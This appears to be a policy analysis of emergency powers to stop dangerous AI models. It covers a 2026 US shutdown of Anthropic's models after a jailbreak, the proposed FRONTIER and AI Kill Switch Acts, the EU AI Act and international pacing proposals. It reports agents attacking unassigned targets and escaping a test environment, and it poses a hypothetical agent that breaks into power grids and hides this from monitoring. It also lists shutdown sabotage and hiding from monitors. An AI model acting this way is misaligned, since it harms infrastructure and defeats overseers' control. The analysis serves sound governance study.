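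Administration officials complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the order, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). But agencies had 60 days to design the review framework, and Fable 5 came out seven days into that period. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release several times and heard no objection. CEPA, a think tank, writes that the American and British governments had reviewed Fable 5 before its release. Anything they thought was missing from its safeguards would have been much easier to fix then.

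The White House presented the finished framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other large companies on 4 August. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes some of its contents, based on accounts from people who knew about it. The framework reportedly covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national-security risks, but officials had not clearly defined either term. Developers submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch, and officials from several agencies review it. During the review, the developer's own employees would have limited access to the model. This limit would help address the risk from models that companies use internally before release, a risk that many other proposals overlook.

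The framework appears to exclude models with published weights, even though these, unlike other models, cannot be withdrawn after release. The White House told the companies that it would not publish the framework's text. According to Semafor, some in the industry worried that developers who had not been at the meeting would not volunteer for a process they could not read about.

### How long each stage took

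| Interval | What happened | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Amazon's researchers find the jailbreak | At most 2 days after release |
| Assessment | Officials consider Amazon's report | Less than a day |
| Decision | From the 90-minute ultimatum to Lutnick's letter | About 4 hours 20 minutes |
| Execution | Anthropic disables both models | Less than 5 hours |
| Review | Agencies test the safeguards and negotiate with Anthropic | 18 days |

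The first four stages took less than four days, compared with the two months OpenAI needed to understand its agents' unauthorised traffic that spring. Officials gained much of this speed by leaving most of the assessment until after the shutdown. That can be sensible when a shutdown is easy to reverse and the danger may be great.

The stop lasted longer than the central question seems to have required, since repeating Amazon's prompts on other models should take days at most. The rest of the time went into negotiating, building a new classifier and getting the heads of several agencies to agree to the changes one by one. Lutnick had needed no other department's signature to impose the controls, but several agencies had a say in lifting them. A procedure with this imbalance will tend to produce long stops even when the original alarm was false.

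### The case for the government

If the jailbreak had been as serious as officials feared, attackers could have used Fable 5 within hours, and a public consultation would have been too slow to help. Anthropic ran the models on servers under its control, so it could restore access if the government turned out to be wrong. Officials also had a reason for secrecy, since attackers could follow a published description of a working jailbreak.

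Officials also had few alternatives. Congress had passed no law for recalling a dangerous model, and Anthropic had refused to withdraw Fable 5 when asked. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order "would have never happened" if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, accepts in *The Anthropic episode* that the cybersecurity concern may have been legitimate, and also rejects the view that Washington was deliberately cutting off Europe.

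The need for speed is the best of these arguments. Secrecy is a reason to keep the details from the public, but not from Anthropic, which needed them to repair the flaw. The lack of alternatives does not explain why Lutnick included Mythos 5. That model had fewer safeguards and was already restricted to selected defenders, so a jailbreak of Fable 5's safeguards mattered little for it. Suspected access by a Chinese group would better explain its inclusion, but the government has not publicly shown that this was the reason.

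### The critics' case

Critics' first objection is that Congress never gave the president this power. Just Security argued that a mandatory review of new models would need either a plausible basis in existing law or a new act of Congress. At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Republicans also asked whether BIS should write more rules in advance. Kessler answered that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

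Companies also do not know what they have to do to pass. A writer at the Foundation for American Innovation argued in June that the administration itself did not seem to know which safeguards would satisfy it. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the process an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" in remarks to Politico quoted by PYMNTS. One official had told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration, but this rough threshold does not specify what a developer must do to get approval.

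If the test were precise and public, developers could train their models to pass it. Siméon Campos, the founder of an AI startup, raised this risk in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. The government could deal with it by publishing the standard but keeping the test questions secret, as school examiners do.

Secrecy helps large developers most, since they attended the 4 August meeting. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* warns that a president could approve one company's model and hold back a competitor's without outsiders knowing. Smaller developers that publish their weights avoid the review, which saves them time, but some fear that customers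 will prefer models the government has checked.

The last common objection is that delays help China. Sacks had defended the order against Anthropic, but after the request to OpenAI he warned that the United States would depart from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril". The June delays were too short to do much harm by themselves. If American developers had a six-month lead, the 19 days that Fable 5 was offline would be about a tenth of it. Repeated delays of unknown length would do more harm, because customers and investors would have to plan for them.

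The Chinese models also weaken the case for the order. If Kimi K2.7 can find the same vulnerabilities, an attacker who loses access to Fable 5 can switch to it, while defenders lose a better tool. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue more broadly that export controls cannot stop the spread of frontier AI, but support better domestic regulation.

Anthropic agreed that the government should have the power to block a model. Two days before the order, Amodei had called for mandatory testing of frontier models by a qualified third party, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and the automation of AI research. He wanted the government to be able to block a model that failed, with protection against political favouritism. On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic repeated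 that the government should have this power under a statute, through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Sacks had accused Anthropic in 2025 of promoting regulation for its own commercial advantage, and a large company can afford mandatory tests more easily than a small one. But support for a legal power to stop a model extends well beyond Anthropic. The Center for American Progress, a severe critic of the president, would also let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, subject to public disclosure and court review. Members of Congress introduced bills along these lines in July.

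### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

The export controls were the administration's second major action against Anthropic that year. The Pentagon had wanted to use the company's models for "any lawful purpose", but Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February and 3 March, Trump and Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. They told federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

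Courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic. Judge Rita Lin ruled in late August that the government had violated the company's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). She called the government's record "slim" in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

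Judge Lin's ruling came six months after the first designation. If a challenge to the June export controls had taken as long, it would have ended in December, more than five months after Anthropic had its models back.

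## What emergency powers over AI exist in law or have been proposed?

American officials used export law against Anthropic in June 2026 because Congress had never passed a law for stopping a dangerous model. On 23 July, members of the House of Representatives introduced two bills that would create a power to do so. The FRONTIER Act would give it to the Secretary of Commerce, and the AI Kill Switch Act to the Secretary of Homeland Security. The European Commission has been able to use a comparable power under the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2026.

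Neither American bill had left committee by late November. LegiScan lists six sponsors for the FRONTIER Act, three from each party. According to Targeted News Service, one of them, Democrat Lori Trahan, released a summary of an updated version on 19 November and promised the full text later. The details of the bill's emergency orders may therefore still change. The AI Kill Switch Act is before the House Homeland Security Committee. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill's Democratic sponsor, Ted Lieu, wants it passed before this Congress ends in early January. If the bill lapses, Lieu will be better placed to revive it, because he joins the leadership of the new Democratic majority in January.

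### The FRONTIER Act: an order first, the proof later

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

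The word "imminent" limits the Secretary less than it seems to, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. Since this definition doesn't require the harm itself to be close, a Secretary could argue that a model presents a risk today even if nobody expects a disaster for two years. A judge might read the word more strictly, but only once the developer had got the case to court.

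The procedure has five steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination, after consulting a new under secretary for AI security, who cannot veto it. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing why there is no time.
2. A provisional order takes effect when the developer receives it. Congress gets a copy within three days.
3. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of the request. The government has to show the developer its evidence and prove that the evidence is adequate.
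4. The provisional order ends after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if that comes sooner.
5. To keep the restrictions, the Secretary must issue a final order before the provisional one ends, with a written finding and the facts behind it. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time.

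A developer can shorten how long the provisional order lasts by asking for a hearing quickly. If it asks the day after the order arrives, the Secretary must decide by day 31, and the provisional order ends by day 38. If it waits until day 10, the order can run the full 45 days. If it never asks, the Secretary can issue a final order as soon as the 10 days for requesting a hearing are over.

The Secretary could restrict the whole model or only part of its use, for example by barring certain customers or requiring a safeguard. The power also covers development and use inside the company. Every order must state the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary must lift it once those conditions are met or the danger has passed. In June, Anthropic had no such list of conditions and had to negotiate with the government to find out which changes would satisfy it.

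The bill also bars the Secretary from issuing a second provisional order on the same facts. Otherwise, an official could issue one 45-day order after another without ever having to prove a case.

Some of the other protections are weaker. An official chosen by the Secretary may conduct the hearing. The Secretary must prepare a technical assessment for a final order only if the department has published methods for making one, which gives the department a reason not to publish any. Except for constitutional claims, no court may review a provisional order until a final order follows. Under this bill, the Secretary could impose a suspension as long as the 18-day controls on Anthropic's models and then lift it without a court considering whether the evidence justified it.

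### No other federal route

The FRONTIER Act would make its section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop an order that used another law for this purpose. These limits are the bill's clearest response to the events of June.

An official could try to avoid the rule by giving a different reason. The June letter to Anthropic did not explain the danger, so the company would have had to prove the government's reason before it could invoke the rule. The rule also would not stop officials from restricting a company on other grounds, as the Pentagon did when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. An informal request like the one to OpenAI might count as a forbidden restriction, but a developer that agreed to it would be unlikely to sue.

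If Congress passed both July bills as written, they could conflict. Homeland Security might order a shutdown under the AI Kill Switch Act partly because it feared a catastrophe, and the developer could argue in court that only Commerce may act on that ground. The FRONTIER Act makes an exception for laws that expressly refer to section 8, but the AI Kill Switch Act does not refer to it. Congress could fix this by adding one sentence.

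### The AI Kill Switch Act: a working off switch

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Lieu introduced with Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require large AI companies to have the technical means to halt a model's output, cut off particular users and shut the system down. Homeland Security would write the rules within 90 days and update them every year. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the EU's AI Act contains such a specific duty, although an order to stop a system achieves little if the company cannot carry it out.

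The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency, could order a company to act after deciding that a "covered incident" has occurred. The Secretary would first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Neither could block the order. There are four kinds of covered incident:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
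- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

The last category is very broad. *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) describes it as a risky action that the developer did not intend, but the bill's text does not require the action to be risky. A shopping agent that buys the wrong brand to earn loyalty points might qualify. A shutdown would be hard to defend in that case, though, because the bill requires the government's response to be proportionate to the incident.

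In other ways the bill is too narrow. It excludes anything that happens during structured testing, and it covers only companies that offer the system to others. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face breach and to the Commerce Department's "awkward" use of export law against Anthropic. But Broadband Breakfast points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test of a model OpenAI had not released. Homeland Security could argue that the test ended when the agent left its controlled environment, but that would not bring an unreleased model under the bill. The bill does not fit the Anthropic case any better, because a jailbreak is not by itself any of the four kinds of incident.

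The revenue test creates another gap, because it covers a company only if the company earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so it earned nothing from that model in 2025. Read literally, the bill would exempt new models during their first months on the market, when people know least about them. Homeland Security could close the gap when it updates the definitions, or argue that "technology" means a whole family of models.

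An order under this bill has no time limit, and the bill includes no procedure for lifting it. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also go straight to a federal appeals court in Washington within the first 60 days. A company would therefore reach a judge sooner than under the FRONTIER Act, though the order could last much longer if the judge upheld it.

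### The EU: a power to restrict, withdraw or recall

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict the sale of a general-purpose model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Act calls this a "request", but the Commission can fine a developer that refuses.

The process may begin with the Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts. The panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that a model meets the conditions for the stricter duties on systemic risk. The alert must give facts and reasons. The Commission then informs the AI Board, where the member states sit, and can take these steps:

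1. It asks the developer for documents and information.
2. If these are not enough, it tests the model or appoints outside experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including the source code.
3. It may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers adequate safeguards, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case.
4. Otherwise it can require changes, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

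The Commission can act without an alert, and it does not have to act on one. It can require new safeguards against a systemic risk only after evaluating the model and finding serious and substantiated concerns. The Act does not expressly set the same condition for a recall, so the Commission could order one quickly. But EU courts require measures to be proportionate, and they might strike down a recall ordered without any testing.

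A developer normally gets at least 10 working days to respond before the Commission decides. In an urgent case, the Commission can act first and hear the developer afterwards. No restriction or recall of a general-purpose model under these powers appears to have been made public by early December 2026, so it is unclear how long the steps take in practice.

| | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | AI Kill Switch Act | EU AI Act |
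|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A present or impending catastrophic risk | An incident that has already occurred | A breach of the developer's duties, or a systemic risk |
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security | European Commission |
| Evidence | Preliminary determination, then a written finding | A determination that an incident occurred | Reasons showing that the measure is necessary and appropriate |
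| What officials can order | Limits on development, release or internal use | Anything proportionate, up to a shutdown | New safeguards, restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| Duration | 45 days, then 90 | No limit | No fixed limit |
| Renewal | 90 days at a time, with a new finding | Not needed | Not needed |
| Appeal | Hearing decision within 30 days; court only after a final order | Reconsideration within 5 days; court at once | EU courts |
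| Reporting of the order | To Congress within 3 days; final orders are public | To Congress, with no deadline | To the member states' AI Board |
| Highest penalty | $10 million a day; prison for wilful violations | $20 million a day | 3% of yearly worldwide revenue, or €15 million if higher |

A developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so it could pay a daily fine of $20 million and keep selling. The largest EU fine for the same company would be $1.5 billion, equal to 75 days of fines under the AI Kill Switch Act or 150 days under the FRONTIER Act. Executives would probably worry more about the FRONTIER Act's prison sentences of up to 10 years. Under either American bill, the government could also ask a court to enforce its order.

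### Britain and China

A proposed amendment to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let the government shut down data centres in an AI emergency. This would work even if the developer refused to cooperate or could no longer control its model. The measure would be crude, because a data centre running a dangerous model may also handle a hospital's records and a bank's payments. It would not affect a developer that serves British users from Virginia or Ireland. The power therefore makes sense mainly as a last resort for a system running in Britain that nobody can stop more selectively.

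China includes AI emergencies in its general disaster planning, which also covers events such as floods and epidemics. In *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe the system's four phases: prevention, warning, response and recovery. They find that Chinese authorities are extending the system to advanced AI but are still developing concrete methods for prevention and warning. Zhang and colleagues suggest borrowing from AI companies' safety frameworks, which set danger levels in advance.

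The suggestion suits a system that already grades emergencies by severity and assigns tasks to each level of government. Chinese officials can also act faster than the European Commission because they need fewer approvals, and a developer has little chance of overturning their orders in court. But that speed helps only after somebody has recognised the danger, and Zhang and colleagues find recognition the least developed part of the system. A local official or company manager who expects punishment for an accident also has a reason to report it late.

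### One incident under three laws

Suppose a Californian developer sells agents based on a model that earned it $2 billion last year. The developer has an independent verifier, as the FRONTIER Act would require, and has signed the EU's code of practice. A customer asks one of the agents to reduce its electricity bill. On day 0 the agent breaks into the control systems of power companies in Ohio and Poland and hides this from the developer's monitoring, but it doesn't cause any power cuts.

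The developer's staff discover the break-ins on day 2. They switch off that agent but leave the model on sale. On day 4 the verifier concludes that other agents could do the same and cause a blackout with more than $1 billion in property damage.

The table assumes that both American bills are law, that the developer uses all the time it has, and that each authority learns of the incident only through its own law. It also assumes that both American secretaries issue an order on the day they hear of the danger, which for Commerce is the day of the verifier's warning.

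| Day | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Developer's report reaches the under secretary | | |
| 7 | Verifier's warning reaches the Secretary, who issues a provisional order | | Developer's first report reaches the Commission |
| 17 | Last day to ask for a hearing | Developer's report reaches Homeland Security, which orders a shutdown; the developer can go to court | |
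| 19 | | Last day to ask for reconsideration | |
| 21 | | | Earliest restriction if the developer gets the normal 10 working days |
| 24 | | Answer due; silence means refusal | |
| 47 | Hearing decision due | | |
| 52 | Provisional order ends; a final order must be in place by now to continue it | | |
| 77 | | Last day to go to court | |

If the Secretary of Commerce issued a final order on day 52, the developer could challenge it in court, and the order would end on day 142 unless renewed. The shutdown under the AI Kill Switch Act would continue.

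Homeland Security would have had grounds to act on day 0, because the agent had hidden its actions and entered critical infrastructure. But the company has 15 days to report, so the department might not hear of the incident until ten days after Commerce had acted. A phone call from the power company in Ohio could alert it sooner. The Commission could act before day 21 if it treated the case as urgent, or much later if it tested the model first. A three-week evaluation starting on day 8, followed by 10 working days for the developer's response, would delay its action until about day 43.

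Who can act depends on the details of the scenario. If the break-ins had happened while the developer was using an unreleased model for its own work, the FRONTIER Act would apply, because it covers internal use, but the AI Kill Switch Act and the EU's power to take a model off the market would not. If the agent had instead caused an accident that killed 12 people and could not happen again, Homeland Security could order a shutdown, but Commerce could not, because there would be no remaining risk of a larger disaster.

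### When the danger comes before the incident

Suppose researchers find that a model can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus, but nobody has used it that way yet. The AI Kill Switch Act gives Homeland Security no power to act, because no covered incident has occurred. The FRONTIER Act and the EU's AI Act let officials act on the risk.

Like California's law, the FRONTIER Act counts only the harm from a single incident, so it would miss harm that builds up across many cases. A shutdown may be the wrong remedy for such harm, and regulators have more time to deal with it through ordinary rules.

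None of the three laws sets a deadline for deciding whether to act. In the power-company example, the Commerce Department could receive the developer's report on day 5 and the verifier's warning on day 7 and still be considering them months later. The FRONTIER Act requires the verifier to refer an imminent danger for the Secretary's "consideration", but sets no time limit. Its hearing deadlines protect a company from a false alarm, but it has no similar protection for the public if the Secretary misses a real danger. A 48-hour deadline for the Secretary's decision would fill this gap. Officials might then issue too many orders to avoid blame, but the hearing would let them correct some of those mistakes.

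### Models whose weights are already public

An emergency order works poorly against a model that anyone can download. The FRONTIER Act extends an order to modified versions of the model and to new models trained in substantial part on its outputs. But the order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. Anyone else who has already downloaded the weights is probably free to keep using them. The order could still stop the developer from distributing more copies or publishing an improved version.

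The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut down their models, but a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot shut down copies running on other people's machines. When Homeland Security updates the Act's definitions, it would have to consider how a company makes its weights available. It could exempt models with public weights, which would leave the least controllable models outside the law, or cover them, which would amount to a ban on publishing the weights of the largest commercial models. Congress should make that choice openly instead of leaving it to Homeland Security's definitions. The British approach has one advantage here, because a data centre operator can switch off a copy regardless of who owns it.

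### Hospitals and other users who depend on the model

A shutdown can cause deaths if doctors or emergency dispatchers rely on the model. The AI Kill Switch Act addresses this risk better than the FRONTIER Act. It requires Homeland Security to consider the effect on critical infrastructure when writing its rules, and suggests slowing a model down, disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version. A company under an order must also warn its users as far as practicable.

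The FRONTIER Act has no such duty to warn users, and it does not require the Secretary to weigh the harm of a suspension. The Secretary could exempt hospitals from an order, because the bill allows limits on particular users and purposes. But an official writing an order in an emergency may not know which hospitals use the model or how losing it would affect them. Developers could keep a list of essential customers and test switching to an older model once a year.

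Moving to the older model would not help if it had the same flaw. A hospital would then need a way to work without AI for a few days.

### A weapon against a disfavoured company

Critics of the Kill Switch bill see it as a threat to free enterprise. Charles (2026), in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, warns that the government could shut down AI technology "on a whim". This overstates the power, since the bill allows an appeal and requires proportionality, but the worry has some basis. The bill requires no written finding, its definition of lost control could cover many minor failures, and the order never expires. An official who wanted to punish a company could probably find a case where one of its agents had pursued the wrong goal.

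The FRONTIER Act would be harder to misuse for long, because the Secretary would have to show evidence at a hearing, tell Congress and publish any final order. But a 45-day suspension could still hurt a company that releases a new model every three months. It would take up half of that period, and customers might move to a competitor before it ended. The public might not learn the reason for the suspension, because the bill does not require the Secretary to publish a provisional order.

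Combining the two bills would offer more protection than either one alone. The company could go to court on the first day, as under the AI Kill Switch Act, and the order would expire unless the government proved its case, as under the FRONTIER Act. Judges would sometimes have to rule on incomplete technical evidence and might wrongly release a dangerous model. Congress could reduce that risk by keeping the order in force during the first week of the case.

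### The sponsors' case

Rep. Ted Lieu argues that AI systems now take actions, such as making payments or running transport systems, and that people must be able to stop them. Supporters of his bill say this would also help the industry. Mark Beall, head of the advocacy group AI Policy Network, told Lieu's office that developers who can monitor and shut down their agents will ship products faster and win customers. That may be true when a bank is choosing an agent to handle its payments. But if the market reliably rewarded the ability to shut agents down, there would be less need for a law.

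Lieu's office also cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. The poll is good evidence of public support for that requirement, which is the least controversial part of the bill, but voters who support it may still not want a cabinet secretary to control shutdowns.

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors put more weight on predictability. Republican Jay Obernolte said in a statement from his office that the bill would give developers "clear rules of the road". Erin Houchin, another Republican sponsor, pointed to the July news that an AI system had escaped its developer's test environment, and said such incidents "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Section 8 serves Obernolte's aim better than Houchin's, because it specifies in advance who can stop a developer's model and for how long.

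Congress has disputed the emergency powers less than whether federal law should override state laws. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. The July summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. Trahan's November summary would instead keep state laws that protect people more than the federal one, Broadband Breakfast reports. Lieu also says he would reject a federal law that prevented states from going further. Many developers want a single national rule and may not support a federal shutdown power without it. The dispute over state reporting rules could therefore decide whether the government gets a lawful way to stop a dangerous model.

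## Can companies and governments act together across borders in time?

An American shutdown law would bind only the developers that American courts can reach, and a company that stops voluntarily cannot make others stop. If one of five developers with similar models stops, the other four keep working. Another developer produces the dangerous capability a little later, and the company that stopped may have lost customers and influence.

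### Anthropic slows down

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI companies should improve their models more slowly. AI had begun to speed up research on the next generation of AI, and in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, agents had attacked targets nobody had given them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the internet.

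The essay sets out three steps. First, each company would let in outside evaluators, as Anthropic has promised to do. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, the governments of those countries would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic could take only the first step alone. Amodei warned that parts of the second would need government support for legal reasons. Competition law, for example, often bars rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

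In November, Anthropic also delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that pretraining will not start before January. Amodei called the delay of at least six weeks "very substantial" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. No incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it pursues the aims its developers intend.

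The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. According to Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the estimate assumes that Anthropic's research continues during the delay. Researchers can keep improving their methods on existing models, so the postponed run should start with better methods and make up most of the lost time. Lifland thinks the group's computer model slightly underestimates the effect.

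The same group expects more from a waiting period, during which a developer is not allowed to use a new model for AI research. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait, and Amodei wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days.

| Measure | Main assumption | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay of one pretraining run | Research continues | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for each new model | It applies throughout the period of rapid self-improvement | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research |
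| 60–90-day wait for each new model | It starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement | About 2 months to full automation of AI research |

A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies again to every model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the group's model themselves and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only about four months, because researchers would keep using the best model already approved. That is well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes to gain.

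These figures all come from one uncertain model, and Lifland's group wants a full pause, so it has a reason to stress how little a short delay achieves. The two-to-three-day estimate also covers only when dangerous capabilities arrive. Six weeks of security work could prevent a theft of the weights even if those capabilities arrived no later.

If American companies are at most a year ahead of Chinese ones, as Amodei estimates, slowing down for a year or two in the United States alone could use up their whole lead. Amodei wants to keep export controls on China while seeking cooperation on safety, and rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, and so probably requires a deal with China. He would pause as soon as possible to show that the United States was serious,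 then negotiate. The two disagree mainly about how long it will take to learn to build advanced AI systems safely, which nobody can yet estimate well.

### Going first or signing together

A company that acts first may still change what others do. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When Anthropic hires someone who chose the company because of a safety practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few of these conversations, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice.

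Evaluator access gives this argument some support. After Anthropic committed to it, OpenAI did the same, and a White House accord later recommended similar steps for the industry. But letting evaluators in is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than delaying its next product, so it is weaker evidence that rivals will copy a delay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's strategy also encourages others to race toward superintelligence. Amodei concedes part of this, accepting that a leading company has more influence on safety but also accelerates the field.

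A conditional commitment removes most of the cost of going first. Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to slow down. In this invented example, the first number in each cell is the value to A and the second is the value to B:

| | B slows down | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A and B would both prefer slowing down together, which gives each of them 3, to both continuing, which gives each of them 1. But A does better by continuing whatever B does, since it gets 4 instead of 3 if B slows down and 1 instead of 0 if B continues. The same is true for B, so both continue and get 1.

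Now suppose each can sign a binding promise to slow down that takes effect only if the other signs too:

| | B signs | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **A signs** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **A refuses** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Signing now leaves A no worse off if B refuses, and raises A's result from 1 to 3 if B signs. Each company has to trust that it would detect cheating, but it doesn't have to trust the other's intentions. Suppose a company that cheats gets 4 when nobody notices and 1 when the agreement collapses. Cheating then gives a better result on average than complying if the chance of detection is below one in three. Evaluators inside each company would make detection more likely, even without the power to stop anything.

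With more companies, the number of required signatures starts to matter. If four of five must sign, each would prefer to be the one that stays out and keeps working while the others slow down. Requiring all five removes that incentive but lets any one of them block the agreement or demand a concession. The Montreal Protocol on ozone addressed this by taking effect only after ratification by at least 11 parties that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled. It also discouraged countries from staying out by restricting trade with them. An AI agreement could similarly base its threshold on developers' share of computing power and limit outsiders' access to chips.

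OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a shared limit of this general kind. Developers would commit not to pass certain thresholds until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour better. One threshold would be set on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea as part of a larger scheme but warn that developers could get around it. For example, a model that never used the letter "Z" would predict ordinary text badly but could still be extremely capable.

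### The power to assess and the power to act

Governments could enforce such an agreement, but no international body can yet order a developer to do anything. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members serving three-year terms. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) calls for one yearly report from the panel that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel may also publish shorter briefs, as it did in September 2026 on the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, but it cannot tell governments which policy to adopt.

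At the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, governments, companies and researchers discuss the findings of the UN's AI Scientific Panel. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* explains that the panel presents its yearly report there and can give updates up to twice a year. The first Dialogue ended in Geneva on 7 July 2026 with a call for an inclusive system of global governance. 王 and 陈 (2026), in *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*, report that the next will be in New York in May 2027. A developer that releases a new model every three months would release about three between the two meetings.

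Nine countries and the European Union founded the network of national AI institutes in November 2024. China was not a founding member. Members compare methods and test models together, but the network has no power over developers. Each member's powers depend on its own laws. The European Commission, which includes the EU's AI Office, can restrict a model, while Britain set up its institute without the power to order a developer to stop.

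| Body | What it can assess | What it can order |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Research on benefits and risks | Nothing |
| UN Global Dialogue | The panel's findings and governments' views | Nothing |
| Network of AI institutes | Models that developers or governments make available | Nothing as a network |
| National governments and the EU | Whatever their laws let them demand | Whatever their laws allow, within their jurisdiction |

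Shared assessments are still useful, because many governments cannot test a frontier model themselves. A government that distrusts American companies and Chinese officials may accept a finding by scientists from every region. A Council on Foreign Relations article, *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, argues that the panel's authority depends on balancing scientific independence with political legitimacy. The Trump administration already objects to how the UN selected the panel's members. According to the Inquirer, an American official said the United States would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence.

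The panel also warned in its preliminary report that clear proof of a danger may arrive only after the chance to prevent it has passed, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Adding scientists to the panel would not solve that problem, because some government would still have to be willing to act on incomplete evidence, and others would have to hear about it.

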